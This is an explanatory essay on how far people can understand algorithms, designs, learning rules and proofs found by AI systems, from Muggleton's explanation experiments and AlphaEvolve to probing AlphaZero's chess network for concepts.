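Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues published the first experimental test of the ultra-strong standard in 2018. One of their experiments compared how well people understood programs with and without invented helpers. Comprehension depended on the program's complexity and on whether its helpers had anonymous names like p1. This supports Wentworth's view that people rely heavily on familiar labels when they read an explicit model.

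In another experiment, people could not reliably learn a relation between objects from examples, but they could apply a learning system's definition of it to new cases. Muggleton and colleagues concluded that some concepts are hard for people to discover but easy to use once somebody states them. If many machine-made concepts are like this, explicit code would help people a great deal.

A person can apply a short definition correctly just by following its steps, as anyone with a calculator can run the cosine program. The experiment showed that people could use the rule, which is all Michie's standard requires, but it did not test whether they could predict the effect of changing it.

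### When an explanation makes people worse

The same group then asked whether machine-made explanations could do harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measured the effect of an explanation by subtraction:

effect = accuracy after studying examples with the explanation − accuracy after studying examples alone

Accuracy here means the average score on new cases. A negative result means the explanation did harm. The researchers first tried noughts and crosses with British undergraduates, German schoolchildren and online workers, but found no consistent effect. Adults already played well, and the schoolchildren seemed overwhelmed by the amount of information.

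They therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players take turns to claim nine territories on three islands. Each territory contains one or more resources, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning sets correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, but few people would notice. A program called MIPlain had learned to win noughts and crosses, and the researchers turned its rules into text and pictures, with some adjustments by hand.

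Each participant answered 15 questions by choosing a move, trained on nine more positions, and then answered rotated and reflected versions of the original 15. The 15 questions included five positions each that the player could win in one, two and three moves. During training, everyone learned which of two moves was correct, but only half of the participants saw the explanation. The researchers analysed results from the 58 of 90 online participants whose first scores were neither very high nor very low, 29 in each group.

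The effect of the explanations depended on the length of the win. On two-move wins, the group with explanations did better than the group without (p = 0.028; a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if explanations made no difference). On one-move wins, the explanations had no measurable benefit. On three-move wins, the two groups started with similar scores, but the scores of those who saw explanations fell after training (p = 0.005).

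All three rules were correct, so accuracy doesn't explain the difference. They rely on the idea of a pair, meaning two of a player's marks in a winning line whose third place is empty. For a one-move win, the rule is to make a winning move, which the players already knew to do. For a two-move win, the rule is to make a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. The opponent cannot win immediately and can block only one pair, so the player completes the other. The player can quickly count pairs instead of searching through the opponent's replies.

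Under the three-move rule, the player makes one pair, the opponent blocks it, and the player must then be able to make two pairs as before. The full rule has seven clauses. When the researchers asked people to describe their strategies, online participants rarely covered more than two of these clauses, and a small group of students rarely covered more than four. Nobody gave a high-quality description of the three-move strategy.

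Ai and colleagues explain the results with what they call a cognitive window. An explanation helps only if applying the rule takes less mental work than solving the problem from the basic rules of the game. The one-move rule fails this condition because it saves no work. The explanation does harm if the rule belongs to too large a space of possible rules for people to search. They estimate the size of that space as

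mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

where n is the number of clauses, m the number of templates for a clause, p the number of basic concepts, and j the largest number of conditions in a clause. MIPlain had four templates, two basic concepts and at most two conditions per clause, so each extra clause multiplies the space by 4 × 2³ = 32. Two clauses allow about a thousand possible programs, four allow about a million, and seven allow about 34 billion.

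That formula assumes people learn by searching among possible rules, much as the program does, but these participants had the rule in front of them. The researchers also took the limits of two and four clauses from the same results they were trying to explain. The safer conclusion is that people remembered part of a long rule and applied it badly, rather than that any number of clauses is a human limit.

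The experiment did not involve any unfamiliar concepts. The researchers had given MIPlain the idea of a pair and explained it to all participants, so the length of the rule hurt people's performance. But a rule's length depends on the concepts available to express it. A good noughts-and-crosses player might condense the long rule to "make a threat that lets you follow up with a double threat". The researchers did not test a summary like this, though they suggested teaching complex rules in smaller pieces.

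In a follow-up, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), Ai and Langer found pairs of tasks for which the order of teaching affected how well people understood. They also found cases in which explaining an earlier task helped people learn a later one. So the same program could be more or less legible depending on what its readers had just learned.

Explanations written by language models have not solved this problem. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes a trial in which a language model translated learned logic programs into ordinary prose. Other language models rated the results above explanations made from hand-written templates, yet people who studied them did no better than people who learned on their own. An explanation can evidently be rated highly without helping people learn, so ratings are a poor substitute for Michie's test.

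### Programmers and AI-written code

The experiments with logic programs used rules a few lines long. Two recent trials with programmers used code closer to what AI systems now produce, although neither tested a large program.

*Echoes of AI* (Markus Borg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for other people to change. Nearly all of its 151 participants were professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others then extended one of these solutions, assigned at random, without AI. Those given AI-assisted code were slightly faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment gives no sign that such code is harder to work with, at least when the task is small and a person writes the code with the assistant. It measured the speed of the changes and the quality of the resulting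 code, which depend on understanding but don't measure it directly.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested understanding more directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomised trial from Anthropic. The 52 participants were programmers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They all wrote code with Trio, half of them with an AI assistant that could produce correct solutions, and then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the group without it 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which is a large part of a human reviewer's job.

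Participants who asked the assistant about concepts, or made sure they understood the code it gave them, tended to score well, while those who left the work to it scored badly. Participants chose their own approaches, so the scores may differ because more curious or able programmers used the assistant differently.

Neither trial used code based on an idea unknown to programmers. Trio was new to the participants, but people had designed and documented it, and participants who wrote their own code learned a good deal of it within the session. The programs were short, so volume did not cause the difficulty. The participants who did badly had apparently skipped the work by which people usually come to understand code. Volume is a more likely explanation for the bottleneck in human code review that accompanied Claude's growing share of Anthropic's programming, since reviewers there must read far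 more code than people used to write.

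## Algorithms, instruments and proofs found by machines, and how far people could explain them

Experts already knew the ideas behind the code in those trials, but since 2016 machines have produced algorithms, instruments, learning rules and proofs that no person had found. Nearly all came in an explicit form, such as a formula, a program or a blueprint, and experts then tried to explain them, sometimes for months.

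### Multiplication and sorting

Computers spend much of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. For large matrices, the cost depends mainly on how many multiplications a method needs, so mathematicians look for ways to replace some of them with additions. Multiplying two complex numbers, a + bi and c + di, shows how this works. The real part of the answer is ac − bd and the imaginary part is ad + bc, which seems to require four multiplications. Three are enough:

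```
p = a·c
q = b·d
r = (a + b)·(c + d)
real part = p − q
imaginary part = r − p − q
```

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for multiplying 2 × 2 matrices that uses seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying it twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64. In 2022 Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a method that uses 47, but it works only when all the arithmetic is modulo 2. Anyone can confirm that such a method is correct by expanding the brackets, but that doesn't show why 47 multiplications suffice or whether 46 would. Even so, within days Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer built on AlphaTensor's method for 5 × 5 matrices, applying a series of transformations and removing one more multiplication.

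DeepMind's AlphaDev, published in 2023, searched for faster ways to sort very short lists. It wrote them in assembly language, the readable form of a processor's own instructions. Its code for sorting three numbers used 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human code. The older code compared A, B and C to find the smallest, although an earlier step had already ensured that B was no larger than C. The smallest must therefore be the smaller of A and B, so one instruction was unnecessary. The fact that B is no larger than C is an invariant, like the one that explains insertion sort, and DeepMind explained it when announcing the result.

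FunSearch, another DeepMind system from 2023, wrote short programs that build mathematical objects. One such object is a cap set, a collection of points with no three in a line, in a space where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. In eight dimensions FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. While working on a related problem, the researchers noticed that a program's solution stayed the same when they rotated certain coordinates among themselves. They then searched only for solutions with this symmetry and found a better one. Mathematicians have long used symmetry in this way, but here the researchers learned which symmetry to use from the program.

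### AlphaEvolve

FunSearch changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines. Its successor, described in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), can rewrite whole files up to hundreds of lines long. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the better versions become the starting point for further changes.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. When this method is applied repeatedly to multiply larger n × n matrices, the work grows as n^2.792, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's method. A full explanation would cover both the list of 48 products and the program that found it. AlphaEvolve produced that program through 15 rounds of changes to a standard optimiser, adding, among other things, random noise, a penalty that pushes numbers towards whole and half values, and a limit that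 rises and falls in cycles. Machine learning researchers would recognise these techniques and could say what each one does, but explaining why this combination reached 48 multiplications would take more work.

Within about a month, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic used a known symmetry of matrix multiplication to turn the list into a version that needs no complex numbers. As with AlphaTensor, they could transform the method without an explanation for the number 48.

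AlphaEvolve's results were easier to explain when its users asked for a general rule. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes running the system on 67 mathematical problems in two modes. In "search mode", it evolved programs that search for the best object of one particular size. The researchers could not easily interpret these programs, although they could study the objects they found. In "generalizer mode", it evolved a single program that had to work for many sizes.

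One of the general programs dealt with Kakeya sets. If all coordinates are numbers modulo a prime p, three-dimensional space has only p³ points. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and mathematicians want the smallest one. For primes that are one more than a multiple of 4, AlphaEvolve's program builds a set of

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, or 53 of the 125 points when p is 5. The construction uses quadratic residues, the numbers that are squares modulo p, which number theorists have studied for more than two centuries. A second AI system, Deep Think, derived the formula for the size and proved it.

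In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's set matched a published construction outside a three-dimensional slice, though nobody had given AlphaEvolve the paper. Deep Think's proof connected the set to elliptic curves, which explained why its size includes an irregular term that grows like p^1.5. The mathematicians had not included that connection in the problem, but they knew the theory of elliptic curves and could check the proof by hand.

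The mathematicians handled a related problem, on Nikodym sets, differently. AlphaEvolve's construction used complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse even with Deep Think. They replaced these with simpler surfaces and a probabilistic argument, and obtained a better result, which Tao developed in a separate paper. AlphaEvolve's construction was a useful starting point, but they ended up understanding their own replacement instead.

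Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions already within reach of current mathematics, where the obstacle was the time needed to find the right combination of standard ideas. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. Part of the reason may be how people use it. The researchers got much better results when a specialist wrote the instructions, and AlphaEvolve tended to keep the gist of the advice it received. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes specialists who spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead the system to valid solutions. A design based on experts' advice is likely to contain ideas those experts recognise.

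### A readable rule in Google's data centres

Google uses a system called Borg to assign computing jobs to machines. For each machine with room for a job, AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule computes

score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. A machine with c = m = 0.2 scores −2.4. One with c = 0.1 and m = 0.4 scores −4.75, although the job would take a similar total share. The last two terms are smallest when c equals m, so the rule favours machines on which the job uses up both resources at the same rate. This avoids leaving a machine with spare processors but no memory, which no other job can use. An engineer could explain this within minutes, though the formula doesn't show why it suits Google's mix of jobs better than similar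 formulas would.

According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The announcement lists interpretability, debuggability and predictability among the rule's advantages. Google chose it over an alternative based on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. This is the clearest case of a company choosing a program over a trained network partly because people could read it. But the program also performed better, so the choice does not show how much performance Google would have given up for readability.

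Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes how engineers compiled a trained model directly into Borg's scheduler. They did this because a separate model server would itself have run on Borg, so a failure in one could have brought down the other. The engineers considered it enough to test the model as strictly as the rest of the scheduler.

Other researchers make schedulers readable by building in familiar concepts. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, search for programs in a small scheduling language, and their system learns which existing industrial rules to apply. *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2024) fits decision trees to a trained network's behaviour, so that engineers can correct the cases it handles badly. Neither approach leaves much room for concepts that people don't already have.

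### Detectors and quantum experiments

LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves, splits a laser beam between two arms, each four kilometres long. A passing wave changes the arms' lengths by slightly different amounts, which is detectable when the beams recombine. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for better arrangements in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; revised version in *Physical Review X*, 2025). They simulated a grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters that could imitate many kinds of detector depending on its settings. Even a 3 × 3 grid has up to 187 settings. In about 1.5 million processor-hours, the search found more than 50 designs that, in simulation, outperformed LIGO's planned next-generation detector, even after the researchers had optimised that detector for the same task.

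The researchers knew what every number in these blueprints stood for, such as the reflectivity of a mirror or the length of a gap, but they still couldn't tell how the designs worked. To simplify a design, a program set each mirror's transmission to its maximum or minimum and kept the change if the detector lost little sensitivity. The researchers then removed more parts by hand, optimised what was left, and looked for arrangements they recognised. *Quanta Magazine* reported in 2025 that Adhikari's team had taken months to understand one design, which appeared to rely on a noise-reduction principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier.

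Krenn and colleagues explain three simplified designs. The general-use design sends the signal through a three-kilometre cavity, much as in that older proposal. It also returns a little of the light to the detector, which improves sensitivity at one frequency by a factor of 1.4.

The detector designed for supernovae has mirrors weighing only ten grams, which move under the pressure of the light. Physicists already knew that light can act on a mirror like a spring. In this design, the effect amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding only a little noise. The researchers confirmed the cause by making the simulated mirrors infinitely heavy, which removed the amplification. They call the arrangement a new generalisation of the optical spring.

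The researchers found the detector design for colliding neutron stars the least intuitive. They chose to give up half its sensitivity to get a version simple enough to explain. Nobody knows whether a better explanation of the original would have let them keep the full sensitivity.

Krenn had faced a similar puzzle in 2016 with Melvin, a program that assembled quantum optics experiments from standard parts. One of its designs overlapped the paths of photons from different crystals, so that no measurement could reveal which crystal had produced them. He recognised the trick from a much simpler 1991 experiment. By 2017, studying Melvin's design had led his group to a general method, which they named entanglement by path identity.

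### One program for a whole family

A blueprint for one experiment doesn't show which of its features matter for the next, so in *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write a program that produces blueprints for a whole family of experiments. They compare this to drawing polygons. The instructions for a seven-sided figure list 14 moves and turns, but a three-line loop that repeats "draw a line, turn by 360/N degrees" can draw any regular polygon.

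Computing which quantum state an experiment produces is much easier than finding an experiment that produces a given state. So the researchers generated 56 million random programs, computed the first three states that each produced, and trained the model to recover the program from the states. They then gave it the first three states of 20 families that physicists care about. For six families, its best program remained correct at every larger size they tested. Physicists already had general methods for four of these, and the methods for the other two were new. One of those two families describes a row of particles in which no two neighbours both point up. Its states for four, six and eight photons contain 5, 8 and 13 terms, so the pattern is easier to state as a rule than to spot in the lists.

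Arlt and colleagues say that readable code makes it easy to uncover the principles behind these designs. Their diagrams show the same building block repeating as the experiment grows, and each block corresponds to one pass through the program's loop. This is an advantage over a single blueprint, because the reader can see which parts repeat and predict the design at the next size. But the researchers did not test whether other readers understood the programs better than the blueprints. A simple test would give one group the program and another the first three blueprints, and ask both to design the next experiment.

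Another six programs produced the right states for the first three sizes but not for larger ones. One of them also contained crystals that had no effect on the result at any size. A reader could have fully understood its loop and still wrongly concluded that it worked for the whole family of states.

AlphaEvolve's two modes support the same conclusion, since its general programs led to proofs while the programs that searched for one object were hard to interpret. In both comparisons, however, the difference could come from the problems rather than the form of the answer. Short general programs exist for problems with regular solutions, and single solutions to those problems may also be easier to understand than most.

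### Rules for learning

The closest existing thing to an AI system that designs its successor is a machine that designs the rule by which other systems learn. Some of these rules are only a few lines of code. In 2023 Xiangning Chen and colleagues, mostly at Google, searched for programs that train neural networks and simplified one of the best by hand. They called the result Lion:

```
u = sign(0.9·m + 0.1·g)
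m = 0.99·m + 0.01·g
w = w − s·(u + d·w)
```

For each weight w, g is the direction in which the error rises, m is a running average of past directions, and s and d are small constants. The function sign returns 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. A programmer can read the rule immediately and recognise every part, but its developers chose it because it worked well in tests, and they had no full theory of it.

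About eight months later, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin supplied one. Because u is never larger than 1, a weight above 1/d always shrinks, whatever the error does, and a weight below −1/d always moves back up. The group showed that Lion minimises the error while keeping every weight between those two limits. They used established ideas from optimisation theory, but nobody had designed the rule with those limits in mind.

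In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, and many methods train it to predict its future reward. In 2021, a Google group led by John Co-Reyes searched for new rules for this training. One rule it found adds a tenth of the predicted value to the usual squared error, which discourages high predictions. Researchers already knew that the standard method overestimates future reward, so the group could explain the improvement in familiar terms. Some newer searches exclude standard components so that they cannot rediscover them.

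Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further in *Nature* in 2025. In a standard method, people decide what the agent should predict. For example, if an agent receives a reward of 1, predicts a total of 10 from the next moment onwards, and discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9, its target for the present is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Oh and colleagues kept some familiar predictions but also gave their agents two long lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. A separate network took the agent's actions and the rewards that followed as input, and set targets for both the agent's behaviour and those lists. Many agents learned from these targets in many games, and the researchers adjusted the separate network so that later agents would earn more reward.

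The resulting rule beat all existing rules on a standard set of 57 Atari games, and did well on games not used in the search. The researchers then found that the unassigned predictions often rose sharply just before a large reward, or before the agent's choice of action became more or less certain. These predictions also contained information about such events that was mostly missing from the agent's ordinary predictions. The rule used later predictions to set targets for earlier ones, as the standard method does in the example above. The researchers had not built this in for the new predictions, and performance fell when they prevented it.

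Oh and colleagues could say when the predictions changed, what information they carried and how the rule used them. They did not identify a standard quantity that the predictions match, or give a formula that could replace the network. The predictions may be the best candidate for an unfamiliar concept in any of these cases. But the new rule is a trained network, not explicit code, and nobody knows whether a short readable version exists.

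### The proofs of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 papers by an unreleased model, claiming results on 372 open mathematical problems. A proof ought to be the best kind of explanation, since it gives reasons as well as a result, but even a correct proof can be hard to learn from. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that many of the papers run to over 100 pages and that mathematicians will probably need years to work out what the breakthroughs are and how the model made them.

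Some of the proofs also come in Lean, a programming language that makes every step explicit so that a computer can check it. The Lean proof may differ from the one mathematicians read. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), mathematicians were still trying to follow it at the end of October. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge had found that the Lean version did not correspond to the argument in the paper. OpenAI said its models might have produced two separate proofs. If so, a reader could understand the paper without understanding the proof that the computer checked.

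Mathematicians' early reactions give only indirect evidence on whether the ideas are new. In Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that a person with the model's result on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, would win a Fields Medal at once. His judgement doesn't settle whether the ideas are new, because a medal-worthy result can also come from an unexpected combination of old ones. The New York Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) also quotes him, and describes a profession divided between excitement and alarm. In an open letter after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medallists warned that AI companies could close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. The warning concerned how the companies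 work, and it came before the October papers.

In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%. A counterexample is a case that shows a claim is false, and people can often check it without learning why anyone thought of it. The rest are mostly general proofs, which at least give readers an argument to study. OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten results, so mathematicians have little evidence of where the ideas for the others came from.

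Over the winter of 2025–26, language models began to solve problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mathematicians then found earlier solutions to several of them in the literature, some decades old. These cases are a reason to check for precedents before calling an idea new. However, the Erdős problems were easier than the ones in the October release and had received far less attention.

How original an AI-written research proposal seems depends on whether readers search for its sources, because an idea can surprise them without being new. In a 2024 study, Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford had specialists in language technology rate ideas without knowing who wrote them, and the specialists rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. In 2025, Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to search for the sources of 50 AI-generated research documents.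 The experts found that 24% were paraphrases of existing work or borrowed heavily from it. Both studies used older models than today's, so their results may not hold now.

### How many cases needed a new concept

In the table below, "known" means people explained the result with concepts they already had, "extended" means they had to generalize an existing concept, and "open" means there is no full explanation yet.

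| Case | Explicit form | What people could explain | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication (AlphaTensor, AlphaEvolve) | List of products | That it works, but not why so few products suffice | Open |
| Short sorts (AlphaDev) | Processor instructions | Which instruction is unnecessary, and why | Known |
| Cap sets and related problems (FunSearch) | Short program | A symmetry that led to a better solution | Known |
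| Google's scheduling rule | One formula | Why it favours balanced machines | Known |
| Kakeya sets | General program | Size, proof and related theory | Known |
| Nikodym sets | General program | A simpler replacement | Known |
| Melvin's quantum experiment | Blueprint | Path identity, after about a year | Extended |
| General-purpose detector | Blueprint | A simplified version | Known |
| Supernova detector | Blueprint | A new form of optical spring | Extended |
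| Neutron-star detector | Blueprint | A version with half the sensitivity | Known |
| Two new families of quantum experiments | General program | The repeating building block | Known |
| Lion | Three lines of code | A full theory, after about eight months | Known |
| Co-Reyes and colleagues' learning rule | One formula | Why it corrects overestimates | Known |
| Oh and colleagues' learning rule | None (trained network) | When its predictions change and what they carry | Open |
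| The proofs of 2026 | Papers, some with Lean code | Too early to say | Open |

People explained 12 of the 15 cases, ten using only known concepts and two using an extended concept. None of the 12 clearly required a concept with no close human precedent. Some of these classifications are matters of judgement. A stricter reader might move the neutron-star detector and Nikodym sets to "open", because in both cases the version that people explained is not the one the machine found.

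The count almost certainly makes machine-made designs look more familiar than they are, because published cases are mostly the ones somebody managed to explain. Krenn and colleagues worked through three of their more than 50 detectors in detail and invited other researchers to study the rest. Companies also have little reason to explain a result that already works. Google DeepMind (2026) reports in a May update that the software company Schrödinger used AlphaEvolve to make some of its chemistry models about four times faster, and Schrödinger benefits whether or not anyone understands the speedup. People also chose the problems, the tests and often the starting programs in these cases, which would tend to keep the results close to what they already knew. An AI system that designed its own successor might choose all three itself.

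## How chess concepts were extracted from AlphaZero

In most of those cases, researchers had a finished design and tried to explain it. Some researchers have instead searched inside a strong chess program for concepts before they had anything to explain. They used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi at a superhuman level and was trained without human games.

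### How AlphaZero plays and learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program. For any position, the network produces a probability for each possible next move and a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game. The search program uses Monte Carlo tree search to follow one line of moves after another from the current position. It favours moves that the network rates as promising and moves that have led to good positions so far. When it reaches a position it has not yet examined, it uses the network's estimate of that position to update the score of every move on the way there. In training, the program followed 800 such lines before each move, and after the opening it played the move it had tried most often.

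*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes how AlphaZero learns chess entirely from self-play. The network starts with random weights, and training brings its move probabilities closer to those of the search and its estimates of who will win closer to the actual results. Because the search looks ahead, its choices are slightly better than the network's first guesses, so the network improves by copying them. The researchers trained the network for a million steps and updated the version used for self-play every thousand steps.

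A student could therefore read the rules of chess and the search program in AlphaZero's code, but the knowledge that makes the search strong is in the network's weights. Byrnes described the same arrangement in today's AI systems. The network takes in 7,616 numbers, 119 for each of the 64 squares, which record the last eight positions and details such as castling rights. It passes them through 20 main layers, each of which produces 16,384 new numbers, called activations. Researchers have to look for AlphaZero's concepts in these activations.

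### Familiar concepts inside the network

The journal version of that study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), tested whether the activations contain concepts that chess players already use. The researchers treated each concept as a function that assigns a number to every position. For "has both bishops", the number is 1 or 0. For harder concepts, they borrowed formulas from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written scores for things such as king safety, mobility and threats. They also wrote 116 functions of their own.

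For each concept, they fitted a probe, a weighted sum that tries to recover the concept's value c from the activations z of one layer:

c ≈ w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

The researchers fitted each probe's weights w and constant b on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero, and scored the probe on 30,000 other positions. They did this for every layer and for many versions of the network saved during training. A probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to training, such as the concept being easy to read off the board. The researchers therefore fitted the same probes to the raw input and to an untrained network to see what training had added.

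For many concepts, the probes scored poorly until about 32,000 training steps. After that, the scores rose quickly through the early layers and levelled off by about the tenth. The researchers also fitted a formula that predicts AlphaZero's estimate of the result from the difference between the two sides' counts of each kind of piece. After about 128,000 steps, the piece values in this formula were close to those beginners learn from books. Material mattered early in training, and king safety and mobility became important later.

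Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, reached similar conclusions by studying games between four saved versions before he had seen the other results. He thought the version saved at 16,000 training steps lost to the 32,000-step version because it misjudged the value of material, and that the 64,000-step version's main advantage over the 32,000-step one was a better understanding of king safety.

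The match with human concepts was incomplete. The probe for Stockfish's threats score became more accurate during training, then less accurate as AlphaZero grew stronger. AlphaZero may have moved away from the human idea of a threat, or only from the simplified version in Stockfish's formula.

In all 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish's formula did, Black's queen could be captured. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture in progress because its search follows such exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so McGrath and colleagues suggested that its network has to learn to look ahead a little. People had to know how both engines search to explain this difference.

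AlphaZero's opening preferences also developed differently from those of human players. Its network began with all 20 possible first moves about equally likely and then narrowed them down, whereas players in the earliest recorded games nearly always moved the king's pawn two squares, and later generations widened the choice. The network's preferences varied between training runs. In a well-known position from the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs gave a knight move a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave nearly as much to a pawn move. Many experts consider the two moves equally good. If concepts vary between runs in the same way, a concept found in one trained network may be missing from another.

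A good probe score shows that a concept can be recovered from the activations, but not that the network uses it to choose moves. A probe can also find only concepts that somebody has already written down as functions. McGrath and colleagues thought the levelling-off in scores after the tenth layer showed that their concepts covered only the earlier part of the network's computation. They also used a method that splits activations into recurring patterns without labels, and most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained.

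### Searching for concepts without names

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack. They first described the project in a 2023 preprint. Their best-known example is a Go move that AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised both him and the commentators, and Go players still discuss it.

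Schut and colleagues assumed that the network represents a concept as a concept vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by the matching entry and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position. A probe's weights also form such a vector, but they come from a concept that somebody has already defined, and the researchers had to find vectors without such a definition.

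The researchers compared positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games to decide which layers to search, using 17,184 positions from each source. Running the network on one set gives a table of numbers with a row for each position and a column for each activation. The rank of the table is the number of independent directions among its rows. For example, the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have rank 2, because the third row is the sum of the first two.

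| | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Largest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, the last of the main stack in the researchers' numbering, the network's activations span 412 more directions for AlphaZero's games than for human games, or about 5% more. At layer 23, in the part of the network that chooses moves, they span 227 more. The inputs from the two sets of games have almost the same rank, so more varied board positions alone don't explain the difference. Schut and colleagues took the difference as a sign that these layers might hold concepts missing from human games, and they searched both.

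They then searched AlphaZero's games for useful positions, keeping those where two versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Elo is the standard measure of playing strength, and a 75-point gap means the stronger side should score about 61% against the weaker. Whatever changed the preferred move in these positions was probably learned late in training, after the basics.

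For each position, the search provides a line of moves that it chose and other lines that it considered and rejected. The researchers looked for the simplest vector whose score is higher along the chosen line:

```
minimise    |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to  v · z⁺(t)  ≥  v · z⁻(t, j)
            for every t up to T and every j up to T − 5
```

Here v is the concept vector and n is the number of activations in the layer. The vector z⁺(t) contains the activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻(t, j) contains those after t moves of a rejected line that leaves the chosen one at move j. The chosen line is T moves long, counting both sides' moves, and the dot means "multiply matching entries and add". The researchers think of a concept as a minimal unit, so they minimise the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. This pushes most entries to exactly zero, and the vector therefore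 uses only a few activations.

Suppose there are only three activations. After one move, the chosen line gives (4, 1, 2) and the rejected line (2, 1, 3), and after two moves they give (3, 2, 2) and (1, 3, 1). The zero vector meets every condition as written, so a working version has to require a minimum gap between the two lines' scores. The size of the gap only changes the scale of the answer. With a gap of 1, the best vector is (0.5, 0, 0), which scores the chosen line 2 and then 1.5, and the rejected line 1 and then 0.5. The second and third activations also differ between the lines, but the first is enough to separate them.

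A plan can also be good because it prevents something, such as losing a piece, so the researchers allowed concepts with the inequality reversed. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because it might have chosen between them arbitrarily.

The optimisation will nearly always find a vector, whether or not there is a general chess idea behind the chosen line. A line ten moves deep gives at most about 60 conditions, while the vector at layer 19 has 16,384 adjustable entries, so some vector satisfies every condition as long as the differences between the lines are linearly independent. Schut and colleagues tested the optimisation on concepts with known labels, where it recovered good vectors from little data. But they acknowledged that many of the vectors found without labels would represent familiar concepts or apply to only one position. The results therefore depend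 heavily on the filters applied afterwards.

### Filtering by teachability

A vector that represents a real concept should apply to more than the position it came from. So for each vector, the researchers searched for prototypes, which are other positions where its score is also higher along the line the search chose than along the alternatives. In one prototype, White's queen and rooks point at an exposed black king, and most players would press the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any label oversimplifies it.

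They then tested whether a weaker player, an earlier version of the AlphaZero network, could learn from the prototypes. For this student, they chose the latest version whose preferred move matched that of the full network, the teacher, on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to copy the teacher's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then measured how often the two agreed on the rest. They trained another student the same way on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to show how much of the gain comes simply from copying a stronger player.

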